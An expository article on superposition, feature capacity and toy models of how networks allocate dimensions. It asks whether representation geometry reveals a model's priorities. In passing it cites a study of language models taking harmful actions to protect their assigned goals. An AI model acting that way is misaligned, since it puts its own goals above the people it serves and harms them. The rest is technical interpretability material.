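# What the Geometry of Learned Representations Reveals About a Model's Priorities

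## What importance and geometry mean in a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which become the input to the next layer. If the list is treated as coordinates, each input becomes a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers have found that some concepts lie along straight directions in these spaces, related concepts cluster together, and the months of the year can form a ring. Such arrangements are commonly called the "geometry of learned representations."

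The arrangement does not reliably rank concepts by importance to the model, because "importance" has at least four meanings here, and a concept often ranks high in one sense but not in another. A concept can have plenty of room to itself, or account for much of the spread among the points, without being important in other senses. If the ranking were reliable, someone could inspect a large language model (a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text) and learn which considerations would most influence it before it had done anything.

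### Directions, dot products and variance

A layer with only two neurons turns every input into a pair of numbers, the activation vector, which is a point in a plane. (Layers in large models have thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same.) A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "the day is Monday", and its feature direction is the vector the network uses to represent it. Suppose the French direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the Monday direction is (−0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. For a French text, the network adds 10 times the French direction, which is (8, 6). For a text about a Monday, it adds 5 times the Monday direction, which is (−3, 4). The activation vector for a French text about a Monday is the sum of the two, (5, 10).

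A dot product recovers the amount of each feature in an activation. We compute it by multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The activation (5, 10) has a dot product of 4 + 6 = 10 with the French direction and −3 + 8 = 5 with the Monday direction, which are exactly the amounts that went in. They match exactly because the two directions are at right angles, so the dot product of one with the other is zero. For vectors of length 1, the dot product measures how far their directions overlap, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

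In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe whole activation vectors as sums of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The idea that real networks work like this is called the linear representation hypothesis. What counts as a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, which seemed too loose, and counting only properties that people can understand, which would exclude those a network had discovered and people had not. They worked with a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. In the example above, both neurons respond to French and to Monday only because of how the feature directions lie relative to the neuron axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Feature Superposition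 in Neural Networks* by rotating a pair of perpendicular directions, each aligned with a neuron, through 45°. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

Suppose that four kinds of text are equally common: neither French nor about a Monday, French only, Monday only, and both. Their activations are (0, 0), (8, 6), (−3, 4) and (5, 10). Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out they are. Along the French direction the points sit at 0 or 10, which gives a variance of 25. Along the Monday direction they sit at 0 or 5, which gives 6.25. The total is 31.25, so French explains 80% of the variance and Monday 20%. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions without any labels. It picks the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction at right angles to the first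 that has the most remaining variance, and so on. Here it would return the French direction and then the Monday direction, but only because the two features are independent and at right angles. If French texts tended to be about Mondays, the first component would be a blend of the two directions.

On these numbers, French looks four times as important as Monday. But suppose the next layer multiplies the French readout by 1 and the Monday readout by 4. Removing French then changes the result by 10, and removing Monday changes it by 20. The four points in the plane are the same as before, and the multipliers can't be worked out from them. Many methods of analysis, including PCA, treat variance as a stand-in for a signal's importance, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases*, but that assumption may fail.

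### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A layer with a thousand neurons has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but a network may have use for many more features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) defines superposition by two conditions: every feature direction in the set overlaps with at least one other, and some readout still recovers every feature to within a chosen tolerance. The simplest example is three directions in a plane, at 120° to each other. Each pair has a dot product of −½, so when one feature is active with value 1, the readouts of the other two are −½ although neither is present. This false signal is called interference. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes it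 here and makes the readout exact. But when all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel out, and no readout could distinguish that case from one in which nothing is active. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are rarely active and so rarely active together.

A trained network doesn't come with a list of its features, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can estimate one. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations, using a middle layer with many more neurons than the layer it reads. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) contrasts this wide layer with the narrow bottleneck of an ordinary autoencoder. Training keeps most of the SAE's middle neurons at zero on any one input, so the SAE reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary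 is called a latent, and it is only a candidate feature. Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it, but Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. Enlarging the dictionary may also replace one latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

Finding out whether a network uses a feature requires an intervention, which means changing an activation inside the running model and comparing the outputs before and after. Ablation removes a feature by replacing the activation x with x − (x·r)r, where r is the feature's direction, with length 1. Ablating Monday from (5, 10) subtracts 5 times (−0.6, 0.8) and leaves (8, 6), the activation of a French text with no Monday in it. Steering instead adds some multiple k of the direction, giving x + kr. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction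 in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses essentially these formulas, but also rescales the ablated vector to its original length.

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the activation at one layer and one position, runs the second to see its normal output, and then runs the second again with the saved activation in place of its own. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the saved activation held enough information to change it; if the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else. Ablation, by contrast, tests whether the model needs the feature. Both results hold only for the kind of input tested, a condition that *From Approximation to Emergence*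 (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, includes in its account of these methods.

### Four senses of importance

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. The loss weight of a feature is how much an error on that feature adds to the loss. Papers on toy models call this "importance", and Elhage and colleagues define it exactly, as a multiplier on the squared error. The term is less exact for natural tasks. In a network that distinguishes dog breeds, a detector for floppy ears may lower the loss a great deal, while some other detector hardly changes it.

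A feature's importance, meaning its weight in the loss, is different from its frequency in the training data. The two are easy to confuse because a rare feature with a heavy weight can add as much to the total loss as a common one with a light weight. Frequency also seems to have its own effect on representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examines factual relations, such as the one between France and Paris. It found a strong correlation, at every stage of pretraining, between how often the two terms of a fact occur together in the training text and whether the model represents the relation linearly.

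A model uses a feature to the extent that its output changes when someone removes or alters the feature. This is a stronger claim than saying the feature is present. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from weakest to strongest. The first three are that the activations carry some information about the feature, that a given type of readout can recover it accurately, and that its direction can be identified. The geometry of activations bears on these three levels. The fourth is that a reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour. The fifth, where claims about use begin, is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the supposed pathway. The sixth is that the whole account predicts cases it wasn't fitted to.

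Two experiments show how wide the gap can be between finding a direction in a model's activations and knowing what it does. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tests Qwen2.5 models of all sizes on questions about cause and effect whose right answers run against common sense. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, found the causal direction with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, while the accuracy of the models' yes-or-no answers stayed between 0.35 and 0.53. Erasing the causal information disturbed the models' internal comparison of paired prompts, but pushing on that one direction was not enough to flip the answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a language model at the low point of a temporary dip in its accuracy during training. Subtracting a direction that separated prompts with a repeated mention from prompts without one lowered accuracy from 0.317 to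 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230. The direction had looked like the cause of the dip, but if it were, subtracting it should have raised accuracy.

Priority, the last sense, is how much a consideration weighs when the model must choose between courses of action. A feature can be high in use and low in priority. For example, "this text is French" may change nearly every word of a reply without affecting whether the model agrees to help with a fraud. Researchers infer priorities from choices, for instance by fitting a utility function to a model's forced choices between pairs of outcomes. A review of such work in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes that models do express structured priorities when values conflict, but that these depend on how they are elicited. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics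 of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that, across ten models, abstract, system-oriented values tended to rank lower in concrete conflicts than on a questionnaire, while pragmatic, personal values tended to rank higher. A fixed ranking derived from a model's geometry could therefore match at most one of those two orders.

The commonest word in English shows frequency and use coming apart. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, deleted every "a", "an" and "the" from the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B went from 0.430 to 0.415, and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.362 to 0.356. With four answers to choose from, guessing scores 0.25, so the first model lost about a twelfth of its margin over chance. The articles rarely decide an answer, then, but they are not dead weight. The same researchers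 could reconstruct the preceding text better from the activations at articles and punctuation marks than from those at nouns, and deleting all the common function words took Llama-3-8B down to 0.365. (Deleting a word from the text is also a cruder test than ablating a feature inside the model.)

"Not" is a contrary case, because it should change the answer to a question but often doesn't change a model's response. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases; for Claude Sonnet 5 the figure was 60.3%. In the rest, the model still gave its original answer, such as "Madrid". Yet negation does have a direction in activation space, and that direction affects the answer.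 Yoon and colleagues averaged the change in activation caused by negation, then subtracted that average from Gemma 3-12B's activations in cases where the model had handled the negation correctly. This restored the original answer up to 48.6% of the time.

### Reading the causes back from the geometry

Training produces a geometry from the loss weights, the sparsity of the features, the correlations between them and the task itself. Inferring importance from geometry means reasoning from this effect back to its causes, which makes it an inverse problem. A hospital scanner solves an inverse problem when it computes a picture of an organ from X-ray measurements, but other inverse problems have no unique answer. For example, a small object close by and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, so we can't tell from the image alone which it was.

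The room a feature gets in a network's geometry can depend on how often the feature is active, not only on its loss weight. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, with equal loss weights and each feature active 5% of the time. The directions formed a regular pentagon. When the experimenters made one feature more frequent without changing its loss weight, the others moved away and left it more room. When they made it rarer, the others closed in. Someone who saw only the stretched pentagon might wrongly attribute the extra room to a heavier loss weight. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature at zero, so a small change in frequency can also change the geometry suddenly.

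Correlation and task are also possible causes of a representation's geometry. Prieto and colleagues find that words that occur together end up near one another, and Lampinen and colleagues find that features that are simple to compute take up more variance than complicated ones with the same role in the output. The question is therefore which causes we can still infer from the geometry, and under what conditions. Knowing some of the causes makes it easier to infer the others. For example, if all features are equally sparse and independent, loss weight becomes a much better explanation for why some get more room than others, though even identical features sometimes get different amounts.

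A feature's use is also hard to infer from geometry, because it depends on what later layers do with the activation. The extreme case, which Lampinen and colleagues borrow from cryptography, is homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step is systematic, but the intermediate results are unreadable. Nobody suggests that ordinary networks encrypt their activations, and the method is too slow for many practical purposes, but it shows that the form of a representation isn't guaranteed to reveal the computation. Interventions avoid this problem by measuring use directly. However, researchers usually choose what to intervene on using PCA or similar tools, so they may never test the features those tools miss. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of another.

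Toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data, make a clean test possible. Elhage and colleagues used artificial data because nobody has a true list of the features in a real network. In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features, gives each one a loss weight and a sparsity, trains the network, and reads each feature's direction from a column of the network's weight matrix. Anyone can then guess the loss weights from the directions and compare the guesses with the true values.

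This comparison isn't possible in a language model. Its loss is the error in predicting the next piece of text, with no multiplier for a feature such as "this text is French", and its features are estimates from probes or sparse autoencoders. Researchers can count frequencies if they have the training text, measure use by intervening on the model, and infer priorities from its choices, but they have no independent record of loss weight to check a guess against. Prieto and colleagues study an intermediate case, a small network trained to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The features are therefore known, and their correlations are those of real language. Every word has the same weight in the loss, so loss weight cannot explain any of the structure the researchers find. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear" what one should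 generalise from the purely artificial models to real networks.

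## How a small network divides its dimensions among features

Loss weight should be easiest to infer from geometry in a network whose builders chose the weights themselves. Elhage and colleagues built such a network for a single job: to squeeze a long list of feature values into a shorter list of activations and then rebuild the long list from the short one. There are n features and m dimensions, with m smaller than n. A matrix W has one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. If x is the list of feature values, the activation vector is h = Wx. To read the values back, the network takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, adds a constant called a bias, and applies ReLU:

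x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The biases have two uses. If the network doesn't represent a feature at all, a positive bias makes it output the feature's average value, the best constant guess. If it does, a slightly negative bias pushes small false signals below zero, where ReLU removes them.

In the training data each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The loss adds up the squared errors, each multiplied by the loss weight Iᵢ of its feature:

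L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The experimenter can change Iᵢ without changing how often feature i is active.

### Benefit against interference

Without the ReLU, the loss has roughly this form, where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of a feature direction:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues call the two parts of the loss feature benefit and interference. The feature benefit part adds Iᵢ to the loss if feature i has no direction, and nothing if its direction has length 1. The interference part is zero if all the directions are at right angles, and grows with the square of every overlap. In this linear network, the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs the interference it causes, so the network represents at most m features. When all features are equally sparse, it represents the m with the largest loss weights, much as PCA keeps the top components.

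With a ReLU, when only feature i is active, with value 1, the interference part of the loss becomes Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)², so a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss. Two features can then point in opposite directions along one line and interfere only when both are active, which is rare for sparse features.

The loss weight Iᵢ multiplies both the loss from leaving feature i out and the loss from other features interfering with its readout. Representing a heavily weighted feature and limiting interference with it therefore reduce the loss more, so we expect such features to get a larger share of the dimensions.

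The first large test used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with loss weights Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ. Each weight is 30% smaller than the one before, so the heaviest is nearly 900 times the lightest. When the features were always active, the network represented the five heaviest in separate directions, all at right angles, and did not represent the other fifteen. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the network represented more of them by placing them in opposite pairs. The pairs appeared first among the lighter features, while the heaviest ones still had dimensions of their own. At the highest sparsities, every feature overlapped with others. A larger network, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and weights of 0.9ⁱ, gave essentially the same result.

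A smaller example shows that sparsity affects how much of the weight ordering an observer can recover from the features' directions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of unequal weight in two dimensions. With dense features, the two heaviest had perpendicular directions and the other three had none. At 80% sparsity, the four heaviest formed two opposite pairs and only the lightest had no direction. At 90%, all five had directions, arranged in a pentagon. An observer could separate the two heaviest features from the other three in the dense network, but could pick out only the lightest in the 80% network. In the 90% network, the observer would find no feature missing and none with a dimension to itself.

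### Ignored, shared or dedicated

Many things change at once in a network with 20 features, so Elhage and colleagues also trained the smallest network in which features compete, with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's loss weight at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often each feature was active, from always to 1% of the time. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The network could leave out the second feature, store it in the same dimension as the first, or give it the whole dimension and leave out the first.

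These correspond to three simple choices of W, [1, 0], [1, −1] and [0, 1], whose losses are easy to compare. Let p be the activity (the probability that a feature is active) and I the loss weight of the second feature.

- With [1, 0] the network guesses the second feature's average value every time, so the loss is I times the variance of that feature, or I(p/3 − p²/4).
- With [0, 1] it guesses the first feature instead, and the loss is p/3 − p²/4.
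- With [1, −1] both readouts are exact unless both features are active, which has probability p². The network then outputs the difference for the larger value and zero for the smaller, so both errors equal the smaller value. The mean square of the smaller of two such values is 1/6, and the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

At an activity of 0.4, ignoring the second feature gives the lowest loss when I is below 0.4, sharing the dimension does when I is between 0.4 and 2.5, and dedicating the dimension to the second feature does when I is above 2.5. If the features are active more than four sevenths of the time, sharing never gives the lowest loss, and the best option switches directly from ignoring the second feature to dedicating the dimension to it as I passes 1. At an activity of 0.05, sharing gives the lowest loss for every I from about 0.03 to 37.5. That range covers all the loss weights in the experiment,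 so a hundredfold difference in weight does not change the two directions.

The losses change smoothly with I and p, but the best W switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues also found these abrupt changes in the trained networks, and compared them to phase changes in physics, such as ice melting. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, for the same network without biases, that found a fourth outcome. If both features count heavily in the loss and are seldom zero, the two weights can settle both near 0.71 or both near −0.71. The network then outputs the average of the two values for each feature.

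With three features in two dimensions, a feature can also get a dimension to itself if the remaining two share the other dimension as an opposite pair. How much room a feature gets therefore depends on how the other features are arranged, as well as on its own weight.

### Capacity, a share of a dimension

"Ignored", "shared" and "dedicated" are the rough grades of a quantity that can take any value from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues call it the dimensionality of a feature:

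Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up how far every feature direction, including Wᵢ itself, extends along the direction of feature i. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use the name capacity and write

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

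The two are the same quantity. Since Wᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖Ŵᵢ, multiplying the numerator and denominator of Dᵢ by ‖Wᵢ‖² gives Cᵢ exactly.

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature with no direction has a capacity of 0 by convention. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have 1/(1 + 1) = ½ each. The three directions at 120° to each other, whose overlaps are −½, have 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ each. The overlaps are squared, so their signs don't matter. Two features that point the same way, as in McGrath's calculation, therefore also have ½ each, although the network can't distinguish them.

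Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities in a layer add up to at most the number of dimensions, so once the layer is full, a feature can gain only as much capacity as the others lose. Trained networks seem to fill their layers. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) ran 3,200 experiments with Elhage's network, using 1,024 equally weighted features in 16 to 512 dimensions, and found that the capacities added up to about the number of dimensions.

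If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between the value of feature i and its readout before the bias and the ReLU. A network can still recover most of a feature's variance when the feature's capacity is one half. Shi and colleagues show this for an opposite pair whose features are either 0 or 1. No linear readout can explain more than half of the variance of either feature, but a readout with ReLU explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of it, where p is the probability that each feature is active. This is about 95% when p is 5%. They stress that capacity depends only on the directions, so it doesn't determine how accurately a network recovers a feature or whether anything downstream uses it.

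### The rule of equal marginal value

Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a limited amount of capacity among features. If two features each have part of a dimension, and a little extra capacity would lower the loss more for feature A than for feature B, then moving some capacity from B to A would lower the total loss. So at the best division, extra capacity has the same marginal value for every feature with a partial share. A feature gets nothing if even its first sliver of capacity is worth less than this common value, and a whole dimension if even its last sliver is worth more.

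This argument assumes only that more capacity never raises the loss and that, for any division of the capacity budget, some choice of directions produces it. If each increment of capacity lowers the loss by less than the one before, the budget spreads out and features share dimensions. If each increment lowers it by more, the best plan is to give one feature its full capacity before giving any to another, so every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

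To get quantitative results, Scherlis and colleagues use a different toy model, one that calculates a single number instead of storing a list. The correct answer is y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², and the network has to approximate it with D neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results and a bias. The features xᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficient vᵢ serves as the importance of feature i. It is a coefficient in the answer, not a multiplier on the loss, but leaving feature i out raises the loss by an amount proportional to vᵢ², so omitting a feature with a coefficient of 1.5 adds 2.25 times as much loss as omitting one with a coefficient of 1.

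Sparsity enters through the kurtosis k, which for a feature with variance 1 is the average of its fourth power. It is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. The normal distribution has k = 3. A feature that is active with probability p, and then takes a value spread evenly around zero, has k = 1.8/p. Activity of 20% therefore gives k = 9, and activity of about 8.6% gives k = 21. (Since the variance stays at 1, a rarer feature takes larger values when it does appear.)

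If nᵢ stands for the squared length ‖Wᵢ‖², the average loss is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

As in Elhage's network, one part of the loss rewards representing the features and the other penalises overlap. By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all features, including itself, add up to nᵢ²/Cᵢ. The overlap part is therefore 2 Σᵢ(nᵢ²/Cᵢ − nᵢ²), and the loss depends only on the lengths and the capacities.

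1. Hold the capacities fixed and find the best lengths. Setting the derivative with respect to nᵢ to zero gives nᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / (k − 3 + 2/Cᵢ).
2. Find the marginal value of capacity. The loss falls by 2(nᵢ/Cᵢ)² per unit of capacity added to feature i, so marginal values are equal when the ratio nᵢ/Cᵢ is the same for every feature with a partial share. Call that ratio λ.
3. Combine the two. Dividing the best length by Cᵢ gives (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2) = λ, and solving for Cᵢ gives

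Cᵢ = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

A result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The value of λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to D.

The expression in step 3 also explains the thresholds. For k above 3, the ratio nᵢ/Cᵢ starts at (k − 1)vᵢ/2 for the first small amount of capacity and falls to vᵢ for the last. The network therefore ignores a feature if (k − 1)vᵢ/2 is below λ, and gives it a full dimension if vᵢ is above λ. For k below 3, returns increase, so the network stops sharing dimensions and gives one to each of the D features with the largest coefficients. With evenly spread values, k is below 3 when features are active more than 60% of the time.

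### Six features in three dimensions

Suppose that six features compete for three dimensions, and that one has the coefficient V while the other five have 1. At k = 9 the rule becomes Cᵢ = (4/3)vᵢ/λ − 1/3. The six capacities must add up to 3, which fixes λ at 4(5 + V)/15, and the capacity of the odd feature is

C = 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3

For V = 1, C is 5/6 − 1/3 = ½, as it should be when six equal features share three dimensions. For V = 0.5 it is 0.121, and for V = 1.5 it is 0.821. The feature gets none of the three dimensions when V is 0.357 or less, and it gets a full dimension once V reaches 1.818. At k = 21 the same steps give C = (11/3)V/(5 + V) − 1/9, which is 0.735 for V = 1.5. As features become sparser, C approaches 3V/(5 + V).

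| Coefficient V | Capacity at k = 9 (active 20% of the time) | Capacity at k = 21 (active 8.6%) | Limit of extreme sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In each column, capacity rises with the coefficient until it reaches 1, so the guess that important features get more room is correct for this network. Someone who knew that k was 9 could also use the formula to calculate V exactly from any capacity strictly between 0 and 1.

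If k is unknown, the same capacity is consistent with more than one coefficient. A feature with a capacity of 0.735 has V = 1.5 if the features are active 8.6% of the time, but V = 1.36 if they are active 20% of the time. The gap is larger for features with small coefficients. A capacity of 0.12 means V = 0.5 at k = 9 but only about 0.34 at k = 21. Not knowing k affects the order of the features less than the distances between them, because a feature with more capacity always has a larger coefficient if all the features have the same kurtosis.

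Capacity does not distinguish between features at either end of the scale. At k = 9, the one feature that differs from the rest would have a capacity of 1 whether its V was 2, 20 or 2,000, and a capacity of 0 at any V of 0.357 or below. The features at the top are the ones an auditor would most want to rank. Their lengths still help in this network, because a feature with a full dimension has a squared length equal to its coefficient, but that depends on the task. Elhage's network has to reproduce each feature at its original size, so a feature with its own dimension has a direction of length 1 whether its loss weight is 2 or 2,000. Features with a capacity of 0 have no direction to measure in either network.

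### How far the rule carries over

A feature's capacity reveals less about its importance in Elhage's network than in the one for which Scherlis and colleagues solved the equations. They compared the two numerically by varying one feature's importance, with six features in three dimensions and six in five, and with three activation functions. In their own network, that feature's capacity rose steadily from 0 to 1 as its importance grew. In Elhage's, it stayed close to ½, the value for an opposite pair, over a large region, as expected from the losses for two features in one dimension. With six features in three dimensions, some features in Elhage's network continued to share dimensions even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other. Scherlis and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry. Their network mixes all the partly represented features in one large group,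 whose members can divide the space in any proportions, while Elhage's forms small separate groups, often simple polytopes, that allow only certain fractions.

Architecture can also affect whether a feature is represented at all. A mixture-of-experts model has several subnetworks and uses only some of them for each input. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) redrew the phase diagram for toy models of this kind, varying the loss weight of the last feature from 0.1 to 3 times that of the others. In a region of low weight and low to moderate sparsity, the ordinary network ignored the last feature, while a comparable mixture-of-experts model preserved it much more often. The feature had the same loss weight in both models, so its absence from the ordinary network was a sign of limited space as well as low importance.

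The rule of Scherlis and colleagues also gives every feature in a network the same kurtosis. Real features differ in frequency, and this can change even the order of their capacities, as it did in the stretched pentagon. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained Elhage's network on 10,000 features with equal loss weights and frequencies that decreased slowly from the most common feature to the rarest. In narrow networks, more common features were more likely to have a direction, and among the features that had one, the more common ones occupied more space. (They measured space with the leverage score, a related quantity that is never smaller than capacity.) Anyone who inferred loss weight from space would therefore have wrongly ranked some features above others.

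Vector length would have misled the observer in the opposite way, because the more common of the represented features had slightly shorter vectors. Guo and colleagues explain that a feature with more room has less interference, so its readout needs less filtering, and both the length and the bias adjust to that.

Some theoretical work does not separate a feature's frequency from its importance. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) numbers its features by "their frequency or importance rank", as though both gave the same ordering. That is reasonable for an unweighted loss, but here frequency and importance are separate causes and have to be kept apart.

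Even statistically identical features can get very different shares of a network's dimensions. When Guo and colleagues made all the frequencies equal as well, with 50 features active on average, narrow networks still split the features into two groups, one with directions of similar length and one with directions of almost zero length. Dropping a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, but representing it causes more interference in a narrow network, so a narrow network achieves a lower loss by dropping some features to reduce interference among the rest. Above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, the split vanished and every feature had a direction. A feature may therefore be missing from a narrow network because it has less weight in the loss, because it is rarer, or by chance.

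Stopping training too soon can also produce a false reading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained networks with 20 equally weighted features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. In the first round of experiments, about 8% of the features still seemed to share dimensions at 95% sparsity, and about 82% at 99%, because the training time had been chosen for common features and was too short for rare ones. A very sparse feature appears in few batches, so its direction takes longer to settle. A feature's low capacity at high sparsity can therefore result from too little training rather than a low weight.

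### Loss weights that depend on context

All of these models give each feature one fixed weight, but in language a feature's importance often depends on the rest of the text. An exclamation mark may matter for predicting what comes next in one kind of writing and hardly at all in another. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a post written as a course project, tested a simple version of this with 20 features and 10 dimensions. The experimenter labelled each input at random as a comedy or a tragedy. Errors on the first ten features counted only in comedies, and errors on the other ten only in tragedies. The features were independent of the label, and the network was not given the label.

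Features from opposite groups shared dimensions no more than features from the same group did, even though they never matter at the same time. The networks represented about 16 to 18 of the 20 features, mostly those with higher average weights, and looked much like networks trained with fixed weights. The post explains this with an example in which a detector for repetition and a detector for exclamation marks share a dimension. In a comedy, only the repetition matters, but the exclamation marks are still present and disturb the readout.

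A reader of the post pointed out that the task was equivalent to one with fixed weights. This is because, if the label is independent of the features, a feature's average contribution to the loss is its average weight times its average squared error. The geometry could therefore reveal at most a feature's average weight. A feature that was vital in a tenth of all texts and useless in the rest would look exactly like one that always mattered a tenth as much.

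The result was different when the experimenter set the features themselves, rather than their loss weights, to zero in the wrong context. The networks then represented all 20 features, with no overlap within either group. This happened because features from opposite groups were never active together, so it is an effect of correlation rather than loss weight.

In real text the other features usually do reveal the context, so the average weight is no longer enough. Suppose that errors on feature A count only when feature B is active, and that each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other. A's average weight is then 0.05. If A and B form an opposite pair, the readout of A goes wrong only when both are active, so every error counts in full, twenty times as much as it would with a fixed weight of 0.05. Sharing a dimension with an unrelated feature does no more harm than before. Training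 ought to push A away from B in particular, so the position of A would depend on when it matters as well as on how much. The post proposes experiments in which the network could work out the context from its input, but they had not been run. One reader guessed that a single-layer network would give the same results as before, because it had no obvious way to use the pattern.

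## Polytopes in small networks and in language models

Elhage and colleagues trained networks whose features were independent, equally sparse and equally weighted in the loss, and called the result uniform superposition. The features formed several regular shapes, such as triangles and pentagons, and a feature in a triangle had more capacity than one in a pentagon. Loss weight can't explain this difference, because it was the same for every feature.

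### Points on a sphere

The shapes come from the interference part of the loss. Suppose that all the biases are zero, that every represented feature has a direction of length 1, and that the features are so sparse that only one is active at a time. The feature benefit then depends only on how many features the network represents, and for a given number of features training has to minimise

Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

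Directions of length 1 end on the surface of a sphere, so the task is to spread points over it without crowding them. This resembles the Thomson problem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as arranging unit charges on a sphere to minimize their electrical energy. Two charges go to opposite ends of a diameter, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces. The match isn't exact, because charges repel each other at any distance, while the formula above ignores overlaps that are zero or negative.

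This difference favours opposite pairs. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps, and they reach that limit only as m opposite pairs at right angles to one another. Pairs therefore store two features per dimension, with no interference unless both features in a pair are active. Triangles and tetrahedra store fewer features per dimension, but their overlaps are only −½ and −⅓, so they lose less when two features are active together.

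### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The average number of dimensions per represented feature stuck at 1 and at ½ instead of changing smoothly with sparsity, and it stayed at ½ over a wide range. The capacities of individual features clustered at more values: ¾, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and ⅜, plus 0 for features the network left out.

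Two of these fractions are easy to check by hand. When the feature directions have length 1, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature, including itself.

- In a tetrahedron, each feature has an overlap of −⅓ with the other three. The sum is 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3, so the capacity is ¾.
- In a regular pentagon, two neighbours lie at 72°, with an overlap of 0.309, and the other two features lie at 144°, with an overlap of −0.809. The sum is 1 + 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545 = 2.5, so the capacity is ⅖.

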